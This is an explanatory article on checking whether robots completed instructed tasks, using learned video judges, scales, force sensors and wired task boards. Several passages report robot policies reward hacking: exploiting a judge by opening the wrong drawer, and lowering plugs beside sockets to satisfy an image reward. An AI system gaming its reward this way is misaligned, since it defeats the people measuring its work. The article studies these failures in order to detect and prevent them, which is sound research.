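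Robometer's training method may explain this. Liang and colleagues drew the mismatched instructions from the entire collection, so most of them probably differed from the video in much more than which of two similar objects the robot moved. A model can learn to reject a cup instruction for a drawer video without learning to tell drawers apart. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which a robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

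### Predicting the failure before training

If this explanation is right, the starting policy's attempts should show in advance when training will go wrong. Luo and colleagues tested this prediction on a second simulated task, in which the arm had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone. The starting policy usually chose a cube by its position, so swapping the cubes usually changed which one it stacked. Wrong stacks therefore mainly replaced right ones, so their score had to be compared with the score for right stacks rather than the overall mean.

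Robometer tended to score stacks higher when the cube came from the lower position. With a near-red decoy, this effect was stronger than the effect of choosing the right cube. With a blue decoy, the choice of cube mattered more. From these scores, Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three arrangements before training:

| Target's position | Decoy | Predicted change in wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before and after |
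|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Near-red | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Lower | Near-red | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Upper | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first arrangement, training on the true outcome eliminated the wrong stacks, so the task was learnable. The third is the hardest test because it adds the blue decoy to the arrangement that went wrong. The policy made a single choice of position for both decoys, and the averaged scores favoured the position with the target.

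### A four-step check

Luo and colleagues turned the explanation into a check that an engineer can make before training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the judge.
4. Reject the judge as a reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with.

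The check needed 120 to 512 attempts, about a tenth or less of a single training run. A simulator can supply the labels, and on a real robot a person can label that one batch from video. The check gave the right answer in all nine studies, and in seven of them the prediction was made before training. On the Franka videos, Robometer's mean score was 0.59 for the starting policy's wrong-object failures and 0.10 for all of that policy's attempts, so the check would have rejected Robometer there too.

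The fourth step requires some knowledge of the policy. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, so its score had to be compared with the mean for all attempts. In stacking, a wrong stack could replace only a right one, so the comparison had to be with right stacks alone. In the second stacking arrangement, wrong stacks had a mean score of 0.52 and all attempts had a mean of 0.34. An engineer who compared those two means would have predicted more wrong stacks, but training eliminated them. An engineer who does not know which attempts a failure could replace should make both comparisons and treat either warning as a reason to look more closely.

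The check also covers only failures that the starting policy already makes and that someone has thought to label. If the policy never touches the upper drawer at first, there are no scores to compare for that failure. Only a measurement that continues during training is likely to reveal a failure that appears halfway through, and covering that failure requires a new batch of labels.

### Putting the other objects back

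When a judge fails the check, the reward has to change, because gentler training doesn't solve the problem. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-object failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point, so smaller changes to the policy only delayed them.

One option is to train a small classifier on labelled attempts, as Luo and colleagues did for the drawer task with 384 attempts labelled by the simulator. In six runs with this classifier as the reward, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures did not increase. Multiplying the classifier's score by Robometer's gave almost the same result, so Robometer added nothing measurable to the classifier. The classifier works only for that task, though, so a new instruction would need new labels.

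The other repair needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, a program returns every object that the instruction does not name to its original position in all eight frames. It then renders the frames again and gives them to the same judge. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show a closed middle drawer and an upper drawer that has not moved, so the attempt no longer looks like a success.

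On the drawer task, this cut the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as training on the measured reward. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and no wrong stacks remained. On the real Franka, policies trained this way succeeded about as often as the ordinary Robometer policies, but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts rather than 24.2%. Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from moving them back.

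Luo and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an object that the instruction did not name had moved more than 1 mm. But in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had also nudged another drawer that far, and training with the rule reduced successes from 88 to 25. Anyone who fits sensors to the other objects will also have to choose a threshold, and should first measure how much those objects move in good attempts.

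The reset works only if training takes place in simulation, because there is no reliable way to edit a real video to show what the camera would have recorded with a drawer back in its earlier position. The reset also hides side effects: if a robot does the task but knocks over a glass, the program puts the glass back and the judge gives full credit. It also cannot correct the judge's mistakes about the named object itself, such as giving a pass when the cube is still in the gripper.

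The experiments also cover only two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs for each reward, and only the drawer policies ran on a real robot. Each policy was built for a single task, and Robometer and RoboReward 8B are small compared with the leading general models. Since the models in FailBench mostly caught wrong-object failures, a larger judge might have distinguished the drawers. But training can make a failure more common even if the judge gives it only partial credit, as long as most other attempts score lower.

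### Judges built to resist exploitation

Developers of specialised judges argue that better training can prevent much of this exploitation. Liang and colleagues tested this by comparing Robometer with a smaller version of RoboReward as the reward for a real robot arm. The policy's success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer, after at most 45 minutes of training, and to 55% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

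The comparison shows that the choice of judge matters, but each of these success rates comes from 20 test attempts. The rates also do not show how the remaining failures changed, and success rose in the drawer experiment too. Robometer's developers had found wrong-object failures in a rival judge and included training examples to prevent them, yet Luo and colleagues' policy still learned to open the wrong drawer. Training a judge to reject one version of a failure therefore does not guarantee that it will reject another.

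Schroeder and colleagues offer more direct evidence about what makes a judge resistant to exploitation. Their judge, SOLE-R1, writes out its reasoning about each change in the video before it estimates progress. Its training data includes simulated attempts in which the robot makes random mistakes and sometimes recovers. When the researchers removed these attempts and kept only successful recordings and partly reversed ones, policies exploited the judge much more often. Removing the judge's general training in spatial reasoning had a similar effect. Without the written reasoning, the scores became flatter and noisier, and more policies failed because the scores gave them too little guidance.

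The drawback of this resistance is that SOLE-R1 often missed brief contacts and gave low scores when it was unclear whether the robot had grasped an object, so some policies received no reward for useful steps. For training, scoring too low is usually better than scoring too high. In recorded attempts with unfamiliar objects, SOLE-R1 also distinguished correct grasps and placements from incorrect ones, which suggests it could help detect wrong-object failures. But in a cluttered scene with an ambiguous instruction, using it to steer a policy towards a particular goal raised success only from 2% to a median of 12%. Schroeder and colleagues warn that policies can still exploit its errors in unfamiliar situations, and that real robots need outside monitoring.

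Gumbsch and colleagues left the judge unchanged and rewrote its instruction. Their method, Demo2Reward, needs three to ten successful demonstrations, with a label at each moment for whether the task is complete. A second model proposes new wordings, and the program keeps those that improve

specificity + 0.01 × sensitivity

on clips from the demonstrations. The small weight on sensitivity means that avoiding false passes takes priority. One search takes between 1.5 and 4 hours, and the final wording often adds visible details, such as the colour of the nut or the exact place where a mug must stand.

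With the new wording, the judge passed none of the unfinished clips of a robot moving a can, down from 26.1%, but it also passed only 68.8% of the finished clips, down from 100%. The search for the wording used these same clips, so the figures probably overstate accuracy on new footage. More importantly, policies trained with the new wordings did better. In the four simulated tasks, which include nut assembly, success rose by up to 40 percentage points. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, success after around 100 attempts was about 20 points higher than with the original wording, and similar to training with a hand-written success rule.

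Demo2Reward needs few resources to correct a judge that passes attempts too early. It is less suited to the drawer problem, because every clip comes from a demonstration of the right task. A wording can score perfectly on those clips without being tested on a robot that opens the wrong drawer, so an engineer would have to add clips of such failures. Gumbsch and colleagues also tested only one task on a real robot, and they warn that a wording may stop working if the visual conditions change.

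An engineer who trains against any of these judges should therefore track the other objects as well as the named one. In the drawer task, two position readings are enough to distinguish a success, a wrong-object failure and a success that also disturbs the upper drawer. An engineer who keeps those readings out of the reward can use them during training to see which of the three outcomes is becoming more common.

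## Weighing the result

A scale works well for checking instructions to move, pour or fill, because carrying them out changes a container's weight. The reading comes from a very small voltage and includes the force of everything that presses on the pan, so the checking procedure matters as much as the instrument.

### From strain to grams

Most electronic scales rest on a load cell, a piece of metal that bends very slightly under weight. Strain gauges glued to the metal bend with it. These are thin strips of foil whose electrical resistance rises when they stretch and falls when they shorten. If ε is the strain, meaning the change in length divided by the original length, the resistance *R* changes by

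Δ*R* / *R* = *k* ε,

where *k* is about 2 for ordinary foil gauges. A load cell usually has four of them in a circuit called a Wheatstone bridge, arranged so that two stretch and two shorten under load. The bridge's output is the supply voltage multiplied by *k*ε. With a 5 V supply and a strain of one part in a thousand, that is 5 × 2 × 0.001 = 0.01 V, or 10 millivolts.

Linux Pro Magazine's *An introduction to electronic weighing* uses the same output in its example of a scale that weighs up to 10 kg. To show single grams, the scale has to distinguish 10,000 steps of one microvolt each, so a 23 g battery changes the signal by 23 microvolts. An amplifier enlarges the signal and a converter turns it into a number. Software then subtracts the number for an empty pan and multiplies the difference by a factor found with a known mass.

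Temperature changes, and tiny voltages where different metals meet in the wiring, can make the reading drift when the load has not changed. On the 10 kg scale, a stray 5 microvolts would shift the reading by 5 g. Some electronics leave the correction to the user. The board in SparkFun's *OpenScale Applications and Hookup Guide*, for example, reports the temperature but does not adjust the weight for it. Creep occurs because the metal and the glue keep deforming slightly under a constant load. A cell that crept by 0.03% in half an hour would be wrong by about 1 g under 3 kg. Both effects are slow, so they matter much less between two readings a minute apart than between a zero taken in the morning and an attempt in the afternoon.

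Vibration from a robot arm on the same table shakes the balance's pan, so software has to average or filter the signal to get a steady number, which delays the reading. *Labference* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated test of robots doing laboratory work, models a balance with a typical filter. The error left after *t* seconds is the initial error multiplied by exp(−*t*/0.25). When a 150 g object lands on the pan, the display takes about 1.4 seconds to come within 0.5 g of the true value. A reading counts as stable only if it has varied by no more than 0.5 g for a full second, so the earliest stable reading comes about 2.4 seconds after the object lands.

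### Before and after an attempt

For the battery task, with a scale under each tote, the procedure is:

1. With the arm clear of both totes, wait for steady readings and zero both scales.
2. Run the attempt and record both scales throughout.
3. When the policy has stopped, move the arm to a fixed position away from the totes without opening the gripper.
4. Wait until both readings are stable.
5. Compare the mass lost from the starting tote with the mass gained by the left one.

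The third step keeps the gripper as the policy left it because opening it could drop a held battery into the tote and turn a failure into a success. If the gripper stays closed, the arm carries the battery away and the scale shows that it is missing. Weighing therefore detects the kind of failure that the camera-based judge wrongly scored as a success when the robot held a cube below the tray's rim.

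Each combination of loss and gain suggests what happened. The last two rows assume scissors that weigh 60 g and a pen that weighs 10 g:

| Lost from starting tote | Gained by left tote | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 92 g | 92 g | All four batteries moved |
| 69 g | 69 g | One battery is still in the starting tote |
| 92 g | 69 g | One battery is on the table, on the floor or in the gripper |
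| 152 g | 152 g | The scissors moved too |
| 92 g | 102 g | A pen fell into the left tote, or something is pressing on it |

A single scale under the left tote would show 69 g in both the second and third rows. The difference between those rows matters in practice because, for the four policies that Arkhangelskiy tested, between 3.5% and 5.7% of operations ended with an item dropped outside the workspace.

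The comparison needs some tolerance. If each reading has a random error of 1 g (one standard deviation), the difference between loss and gain has an error of 2 g, because it combines four readings. This error is small compared with a 23 g battery but would hide a 2 g screw.

Pouring is harder to check this way because the robot holds the source. In *RoboCAP*, Hu, Gillespie and colleagues (2024) built a gripper that senses a container's contents electrically, and trained it to estimate how much had been poured. To measure the amount actually poured, they put a strain-gauge scale under the receiving container. The scale measured up to 5 kg to within 1 g, ten times a second, but they had no direct measurement of how much had left the cup, because material still in the air had not reached the scale. The delay varied with the substance and the height of the fall.

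Falling material also pushes harder on the scale than material at rest. A stream of 10 g per second that has fallen 10 cm lands at about 1.4 metres per second and adds a force of 0.014 newtons, which the scale shows as an extra 1.4 g. This force disappears when the stream stops, and Hu and colleagues found that the reading usually fell slightly at the end of a pour. They smoothed the data, and whenever a reading was lower than the one from a second earlier, they replaced the earlier value. A check that needs only the final amount can wait until the stream stops. To measure the loss as well, the robot can weigh its cup on a second scale before and after the pour.

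### Grams as a score

A scale can also measure how well a robot did. In *Train Offline, Test Online*, Zhou, Dean and colleagues (2023) gave other laboratories recorded data for training and ran the policies those laboratories submitted on a shared robot arm. The robot scooped material from a bowl with a spoon or poured it from one cup into another, and its score was the weight it transferred, in grams. Each laboratory received a video, the score and the success rate, so groups that had never touched the robot could compare their results in grams.

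Each policy made 18 attempts per task with the bowl or cup in familiar places and 18 with it in new ones. The containers and materials were new to the policies. The scooping task used mixed nuts, and the pouring task used wrapped sweets. Using one test material per task kept the comparison fair, because a spoonful of dense material scores higher than an equally full spoonful of light material.

Zhou and colleagues counted any score above zero as a success. By that rule, 69.0% of the 1,895 recorded scooping attempts and 97.7% of the 1,003 pouring attempts succeeded. But the rule treats one nut and a full spoon alike, so the weight in grams is more informative than the success rate. A rule like this also needs a margin for noise, because if an empty scale's reading wavers around zero, half of its readings could be positive.

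The measured weights also influenced training, so the scale was not a held-out check. Policies that imitated the recordings learned only from attempts with a score above zero. The Decision Transformer, another method, learned to produce attempts with a requested score, and at test time the researchers requested roughly the average score of the best tenth of the recordings. But these policies learned from fixed recordings, so they had no chance to discover new ways of raising the reading, whereas a robot that learns from its own attempts could.

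### Counting from the gripper

Arkhangelskiy needed to know how many items reached the second bin and when each one arrived. The first method used the gripper's commands and finger positions rather than a scale. A program searched this data for moments when the gripper opened after holding something for a while, and for accidental drops, in which the fingers went from the width of a held object to fully closed. A classifier then labeled each event as a success, a failure, neutral or unknown, using details such as the arm's location and how long it had held the object.

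The program's count matched the operator's in 573 of 995 attempts (58%). For the other 422, one annotator reviewed each event the program had proposed and corrected its time and number of items, but left the operator's total unchanged.

One mistake makes the count wrong for a whole attempt, so a figure of 58% does not mean that the program misjudged 42% of placements. Attempts averaged about 4.4 placements, so a program that judged 88% of them correctly would match the total about 58% of the time if its mistakes were independent. They probably were not, since Arkhangelskiy describes the matching attempts as clean and the rest as containing more partial successes, accidental drops and odd cases. The program was therefore least reliable on the attempts that most needed checking.

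This did little harm to the ranking of policies. The four policies stayed in the same order when Arkhangelskiy used only the manually reviewed attempts, and their scores changed by two to five percentage points. Selecting training examples would require more accurate counts.

When Arkhangelskiy described the benchmark in May 2026, weight sensors under the bins were planned for later releases but not installed. They would replace the annotator, who could often tell which policy was running from how the robot moved. They also would not depend on the camera's position. In about half of the attempts, the starting bin partly hid the destination bin from the outside camera.

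### Counting by weight

How accurately a bin scale can count items depends on how much their weights vary. Suppose the benchmark's towels weigh 150 g on average, with a standard deviation of 8 g, and the robot has to move 20 of them. Their expected total is 3,000 g. Random differences partly cancel, so the total's standard deviation is 8 × √20, or about 36 g, rather than 8 × 20 = 160 g.

Dividing the total by 150 and rounding gives the wrong count if the total is off by more than half a towel, or 75 g. For *n* items with mean mass *m* and standard deviation σ, the probability of this is about

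2 × [1 − Φ(*m* / (2σ√*n*))],

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. For towels, this gives:

| Towels weighed together | Standard deviation of total | Chance of a miscount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 g | Practically zero |
| 5 | 18 g | 0.003% |
| 10 | 25 g | 0.3% |
| 20 | 36 g | 3.6% |
| 40 | 51 g | 14% |

To keep the chance of a miscount below 1%, an engineer should weigh no more than 13 of these towels together. A more precise scale would not help, because the uncertainty comes from variation in the towels' weights.

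The calculation also assumes that the average mass is exact. Cotton absorbs moisture from the air. If this raised the average from 150 g to 151.5 g, the expected total for 20 towels would rise by 30 g, and the chance of miscounting them would rise from 3.6% to about 11%. Weighing a known number of towels at the start of each shift corrects for this.

A rule that passes any total within 75 g of 3,000 g wrongly fails 3.6% of attempts that moved all 20 towels and wrongly passes 1.6% of attempts that moved 19. Narrowing the tolerance to 50 g cuts the false passes to 0.2% but raises the false fails to 16%. The narrower tolerance may be worthwhile for selecting training examples.

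Weighing the towels one at a time avoids the trade-off. Each towel should raise the reading by about 150 g, and an error of half a towel would be more than nine standard deviations. Rounding to a whole number of towels after each addition stops small errors from adding up. If the robot drops in two at once, the reading rises by about 300 g, which is just as easy to recognise.

The arm has to stay clear of the bin for each reading, which takes about 2.4 seconds with a filter like the one in *Labference*. That would leave almost no time at the pace of Arkhangelskiy's human operators, who moved an item roughly every 2.7 seconds, but the policies had up to 30 seconds per item.

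A second scale also makes some checks possible without counting towels. If the instruction is to move every towel, the starting bin should end at its empty weight. A towel left behind adds about 150 g, however much the other 19 vary. If a towel is lost on the way, the starting bin loses more mass than the destination gains, and the difference is the mass of the lost towel. Variation among the towels that arrived doesn't affect this difference, because their mass is included in both the loss and the gain.

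### Pressure on the pan

A correct reading can still lead to a wrong verdict. A force of 0.9 newtons registers as 92 g, so a gripper resting lightly on the left tote could add as much to the reading as all four batteries. The reading can also be too low if the gripper has lowered an object onto the pan but still supports part of its weight.

Liu and colleagues wrote their rules so that a robot can't complete the task by pushing the balance to the right reading with its hand. The robot has to bring the balance to a target by adding one of four labelled weights (10, 20, 50 and 100 g) to a sample of unknown mass. The attempt counts only if the reading is within 1 g of the target, the right weights are on the pan, the gripper has released them, and everything stays nearly still for three seconds.

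The paper's results all come from trials in a simulator, Isaac Sim. The paper also shows recordings from a pilot with a physical robot, but does not count them in its success rates. The simulator directly supplies the contact information that distinguishes a pressing gripper from a released weight. On a real bench, an engineer has to get that information from another source.

The simplest guard against pressure from the robot is to withdraw the arm before the reading. Joint readings can confirm that the arm has moved away, and the robot's force sensors can confirm that it is touching nothing. The second scale helps detect pressure from anything else, since a hand on the left tote raises that tote's reading without lowering the other. A person's hand will seldom press steadily enough to keep the reading within 0.5 g. A cable or tool resting on the tote can press that steadily, so the totes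 should touch nothing except their scales.

### The wrong object

The weighing task also shows how a scale can detect when a robot picks the wrong object. Liu and colleagues trained two policies on 180 demonstrations each and gave them 50 attempts. π0.5, an earlier policy from Physical Intelligence, chose the right weight in 20% of attempts and completed the task in 16%. Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 chose correctly in 18% and completed the task in 8%. Picking one of the four weights at random would be right about 25% of the time, so neither policy showed any sign of using the number on the display.

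The robot's movements could look competent even when it chose the wrong weight. In one case the balance read 170 g and the target was 180 g, but π0.5 moved the 100 g weight onto the pan and GR00T N1.5 moved the 50 g weight. Both mistakes show up in the final reading, which also helps to identify them, since about 220 g means that the 50 g weight arrived, while 170 g would mean that nothing did. A third system, in which a GPT model controlled the robot, chose correctly in all ten attempts but completed only eight, and the paper links its failures to dropped weights.

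The scale can be used to make these distinctions only because the weights differ. Experimenters can weigh every object beforehand and add hidden ballast to any that could be mistaken for another. If ballast would change the task too much, the objects need identifying markers or tags. Combinations of objects must also have distinct total weights. The four laboratory weights can form 16 combinations, including none, all with different totals. The closest totals are 10 g apart, so the combined error has to stay below 5 g.

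A continuous recording can also show that the robot moved an object and then put it back. If the arm lifts 60 g scissors out of the starting tote and returns them, that tote's reading drops by 60 g and recovers. The arm's contact with the tote can cause similar dips, so it is better to send an attempt with a dip for review than to fail it automatically.

### The wrong arrangement

A folded towel weighs the same as a crumpled one, and a towel hanging over the side of a bin may still put its full weight on the scale. Total mass therefore cannot show whether a robot followed an instruction about how objects should lie.

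In another *Labference* task, the robot has to load two tubes of equal mass into opposite slots of a centrifuge, a machine that spins samples and has to be balanced. The 12 slots allow 66 possible pairs, and only six are opposite. Total mass is the same for every pair, so it can't show whether the tubes are balanced, and the simulator checks their positions. Each tube also has to be within 10 degrees of the slot's axis and at least 60% of the way in, and the robot must have released it.

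Separate load cells can recover part of this information on a real bench. If two cells stand at equal distances *a* on either side of the centre and read *F*₁ and *F*₂, the load's centre lies at

*x* = *a* (*F*₁ − *F*₂) / (*F*₁ + *F*₂),

measured towards the first cell. For the centrifuge, two opposite tubes leave the centre of the added load on the axis, and any other pair moves it away. Suppose that each tube weighs 20 g and sits 8 cm from the axis. If one tube is a single slot away from where it should be, their joint centre moves by 2.1 cm. With cells 10 cm on either side, in line with that shift, the readings would differ by about 8 g. Detecting a shift in any direction takes at least three cells. The scale would have to resolve a few grams under the weight of the whole centrifuge, and it still could not show whether the tubes were fully inserted.

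If the instruction names particular places, the more direct solution is to put a separate scale under each one. A sorting tray with four compartments on four load cells can measure the weight in each compartment, whereas one scale under the whole tray measures only the total. Scales can't detect how the objects within a compartment are arranged, so if the towels have to be folded, a camera or a person has to check that.

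## Sensing force and electrical contact

A scale under a socket gives the same reading whether the plug is fully inserted or only resting on top. Learned visual judges also struggle with this difference, since none of the models that Navasardyan and colleagues tested exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.60 on assembly in the main comparison. Force sensors and electrical circuits respond to contact directly. The strength of this evidence depends largely on whether the sensor is part of the robot or the object.

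### What each signal proves

A wrist force/torque sensor, mounted between the arm and the gripper, measures force along three axes and torque (twisting force) around them. After software subtracts the gripper's weight, a reading from a still arm shows how much load the gripper carries but only suggests where that load comes from. A 20-newton reading could come from a plug that has reached the bottom of its socket, a plug pressed against the rim, or a gripper finger touching the table.

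*Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) avoids this ambiguity in simulation by counting only the force between the peg and the hole and excluding forces from the robot's grasp. The nearest equivalent on a real bench is a load cell under the socket. It doesn't register what the hand touches elsewhere, but it would still pick up a finger pushing on the socket.

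Many arms have no wrist sensor, so software estimates the force from the torques in their joints. For a single joint, torque is force times distance, so a push of 5 newtons half a metre away adds 2.5 newton-metres. With several joints, the software looks for the forces and torques at the hand, *w*, that best explain the joint torques τ in

τ = *J*ᵀ *w*,

where the matrix *J* describes how each joint's motion moves the hand. Joint friction distorts the result. In the single-joint example, one newton-metre of unexplained friction would look like 2 newtons at the hand.

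*ForceHarness* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on a Franka arm. The random noise at rest was only 0.03 to 0.05 newtons, but the zero point shifted by a few newtons when the arm approached from a different direction or turned its wrist. Filtering cannot remove this slow shift, so the researchers zeroed the estimate with the hand empty before each movement. After each movement, they let the arm relax for 0.8 seconds and then averaged the force for half a second. Relaxing the arm cut the median difference between consecutive empty-hand readings from 1.07 to 0.08 newtons (about 109 g to 8 g). They still gave every lifted weight an uncertainty of ±400 g. A joint-torque estimate is therefore good evidence of a change in force within one attempt but weak evidence of the absolute force.

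The width of the gripper's opening shows whether the fingers have closed completely, so it can reveal an empty grasp, which visual judges often miss. A width of 14 mm proves only that something 14 mm wide is between the fingers, and it could be the wrong object. Sun and colleagues used width to check for faults. If it was outside the expected range after a grasp or release, the software did not open the gripper again.

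A strong grip suggests a secure hold but doesn't prove it, because the load the fingers can hold also depends on friction. Two fingers that each press with force *N* can hold at most 2μ*N* by friction, where μ is the coefficient of friction. At 10 newtons per finger, that is about 610 g for a surface with μ = 0.3 and about 200 g for a slippery one with μ = 0.1.

All these sensors are on the robot, so the policy's own movements affect their readings. A policy can produce almost any wrist force by pressing on the nearest hard surface. A circuit in the socket is harder to close by accident, because it closes only when something conducts between its contacts. A closed circuit proves there is an electrical connection at that moment, but it only suggests that the plug is fully seated, is the right one, and will stay in when the robot lets go.

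### Rewarding a live connection

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs and Natural Rewards*, Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019) used such a circuit to train a robot arm. The reward was 1 when the USB connection was live and 0 otherwise. For comparison, they trained other policies with a reward that increased as the pixels of a 32-by-32 greyscale image became more similar to those in an image of the finished insertion.

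They tested each trained policy 25 times with the socket where the robot expected it and 25 times with the expected position off by up to 1 mm. The table gives both success rates for the USB plug. SAC and TD3 are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms:

| Training method | Live-connection reward | Image reward |
|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | 16% / 8% | 36% / 32% |
| TD3 alone | 44% / 28% | 28% / 28% |
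| TD3 with human demonstrations | 100% / 32% | 88% / 60% |
| SAC correcting a hand-written controller | 88% / 84% | 100% / 80% |
| TD3 correcting a hand-written controller | 100% / 36% | 0% / 0% |

Neither reward is consistently better, and the training method mattered at least as much. The paper describes the live-connection reward as substantially better than a hand-designed reward based on distance and force. The results table does not clearly support this, because the hand-designed reward reached 100% and 84% when the policy corrected the hand-written controller.

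The circuit had a clearer advantage in that it did not reward policies for getting close. With the image reward, some policies learned to lower the plug in front of or behind the socket, which made the picture look more like the goal without connecting anything. The hand-written controller prevented this by keeping the plug above the socket.

The study used three connectors, but the researchers could automatically detect a connection only for USB. For the other two, a D-Sub connector with several pins and a waterproof industrial connector, they trained with the image and distance rewards. These two were also harder to insert. Repeated insertions wore the USB adapter smooth and made the task easier, so the researchers replaced it periodically.

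Distance rewards still have the same weakness. *InsertAnything* (2026) first rewarded a policy for reducing the average distance between four points on the part and their target positions. The policy received more reward by moving the part down while it was still off to one side, and its success rate at the end of training was 0%. A new reward scored sideways alignment separately and multiplied the reward for moving down by a factor that shrank as the sideways error grew. The success rate then reached 70.8%.

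Seven years after the USB study, researchers still often use people to judge insertions. In *Event2Reward* (2026), an operator decided whether a plug, a memory module and an Ethernet connector were fully seated. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used pass/fail labels that people entered during training for plug and USB insertion. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) judged the insertion of an industrial connector with a success classifier in its main experiments and by vertical distance in others. Researchers probably still rely on people because a person can judge a new part immediately, whereas a circuit needs wiring for each one. The written success condition can also differ from the electrical one. *Event2Reward* counted a memory module as inserted even if the retaining clips had not engaged, so a factory that needs the clips closed would have to check them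 separately.

### Boards that report their own state

Wiring is easier to justify when many laboratories use the same object. So, Wittmann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Remote Robotic Competitions*, built an electronic task board for an international contest, the Robothon Grand Challenge. The board is a box of 30 by 15 by 8 cm whose lid rests on a load cell that measures up to 10 kg. The robot has to:

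1. find the board and press a blue button;
2. take a key from its holder, insert it and turn a switch;
3. move an Ethernet plug from one port to the next;
4. open a battery case and put the first battery in a recycling hole;
5. do the same with the second battery.

The robot then presses a red button to stop the clock. Each component has its own monitoring circuit. The Ethernet plug is on a short cable whose wires are joined, so it can complete a circuit in the port. Switches detect button presses and the recycled batteries.

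A small computer in the board applies the rules. It won't start a trial until every component is in its starting position, so each attempt begins from the same state. When a circuit confirms a step, the computer records the time in milliseconds. The trial ends when the robot has finished every step and pressed the red button, or after ten minutes. The board sends its data to a public website every five seconds. The data include a running total from a motion sensor, which indicates how roughly the robot handled the board.

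In the 2021 contest, nine teams on four continents received a board, and four completed all the steps. The fastest took 111 seconds and the slowest 437, while a person using one hand needed 8.6 seconds. The separate times also show where robots lost time. The fastest team spent 79 seconds finding the board and 5 moving the plug. It took 0.15 seconds for the second battery, against 1.7 for the person, because an electromagnet had moved both batteries at once. The circuits detect only the result, so a method the designers may not have expected still counts.

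The circuits would also respond to a person's hand, so the jury watched each final run by live video and used the website to confirm the steps. A laboratory that uses a board without supervision needs other evidence that the robot did the work.

*Digital Robot Judge* (So, Sarabakha and colleagues, 2024) gives the design its present name and reports data from ten boards and the contests of 2021 and 2022. At best, robots were nine times as fast as people on specialised tasks, but reached only 16% of human speed across the full set of tasks.

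Later boards cover more skills. TUM MIRMI's *What is a Digital Robot Judge (DR.J)?* (2024), an interview with So by the robotics institute where he works, mentions setting dials, probing circuits and winding up the probe's cable. Leading teams also had to repeat their skills on a discarded electronic device, which tests whether success on the board carries over to real objects. *Evaluating Human-Robot Skill Gaps in Electrical Circuit Inspection* (So, Swikir and colleagues, 2025) introduced another board for circuit inspection. The 2025 contest used a design with a touchscreen and a magnetic pen, according to TUM MIRMI's *When Robots Learn to Grasp Like Humans*. The design files are public, so a laboratory can build a board or adapt one. A board that records every trial shows how many attempts a result took, which most robot videos leave out, as So points out in the same article.

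Not every task board can report its own state. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed four boards for testing assembly, and NIST's *Assembly Performance Metrics and Test Methods* lists what each one covers:

| Board | Skills |
|---|---|
| 1 | Inserting pegs and electrical connectors, meshing gears, threading nuts |
| 2 | Fitting pulleys and collars, threading belts, setting tensioners, threading bolts |
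| 3 | Routing loose cables and plugging in their ends |
| 4 | Building a wire harness from a diagram |

NIST publishes design files for all four boards, and the first is also on sale. The three connectors in the 2019 study came from a NIST board used at a 2017 contest. NIST advises repeating each task enough times to compare robots statistically. The boards standardise the parts and the procedure, but So and colleagues note that an expert must still witness the result when such boards are used.

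*ManipulationNet* (2026) instead has a central team score every submission. Participants receive standard objects and record the robot with a separate camera. This works for parts that cannot carry a circuit, but someone still has to spend time scoring each submission.

### What force adds to images

Some instructions depend on a property that cameras cannot record, such as weight. In a simulated task from *ForceBench* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm had to lift identical-looking parcels and put light ones in a black container and heavy ones in a blue one. The researchers trained the π0.5 policy on the same demonstrations with and without wrist-force readings, and gave each version 200 attempts. The policy put the parcel in the wrong container 86 times without force readings, and 17 times when it received the current reading as numbers in its prompt. Incomplete placements hardly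 changed, at 6 and 7, so the rise in success from 54% to 88% came from better choices of container.

On a real arm, the same change raised success at weight sorting from 30% to 70%, with 20 attempts for each version. A version that also received a summary of the last second of force readings reached 95%. However, that version succeeded at inserting a block in only 20% of attempts, compared with 50% for the version without force data.

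Sun and colleagues' system, ForceHarness, gives a general AI model force readings and a set of movements that stop on contact. In one test, GPT-6 Astra had to sort three identical-looking bottles weighing 294, 204 and 160 g, putting the heaviest on a white plate and the lightest on a green one. It succeeded in 0 of 10 attempts with images alone and in 10 of 10 with ForceHarness.

The two lightest bottles differed by only 44 g, far less than the 400 g uncertainty in each absolute weight, but their order was still reliable because the model compared settled readings from the same attempt. With a USB plug, success rose from 0 out of 10 with images only to 8 out of 10 with force sensing. Part of that gain may come from the force-controlled movements, which the images-only version also lacked.

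Force can also help predict a result before the robot has finished. *Physical-Touch Observability from Wrist Wrench in Granular Scooping* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,700 real scoops across 67 terrains. A model given only the planned movement predicted the final volume with an average error of 30.9 ml on unfamiliar terrains. Adding wrist readings from the first 60% of the scoop reduced the error to 26.5 ml. Replacing these with readings from a scoop on a different terrain raised the error to 33.9 ml, so the benefit depended on the force recorded during that particular scoop.

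These experiments mostly test force as an input to control or prediction, so they are only indirect evidence for using force as a check. They show that a force signal contains information that images lack, but not how often a fixed rule would pass a failed attempt. The verdicts came from sources other than force: positions and release conditions in the simulated parcel task, an operator who looked at the final state in the bottle task, and recorded volumes in the scooping study.

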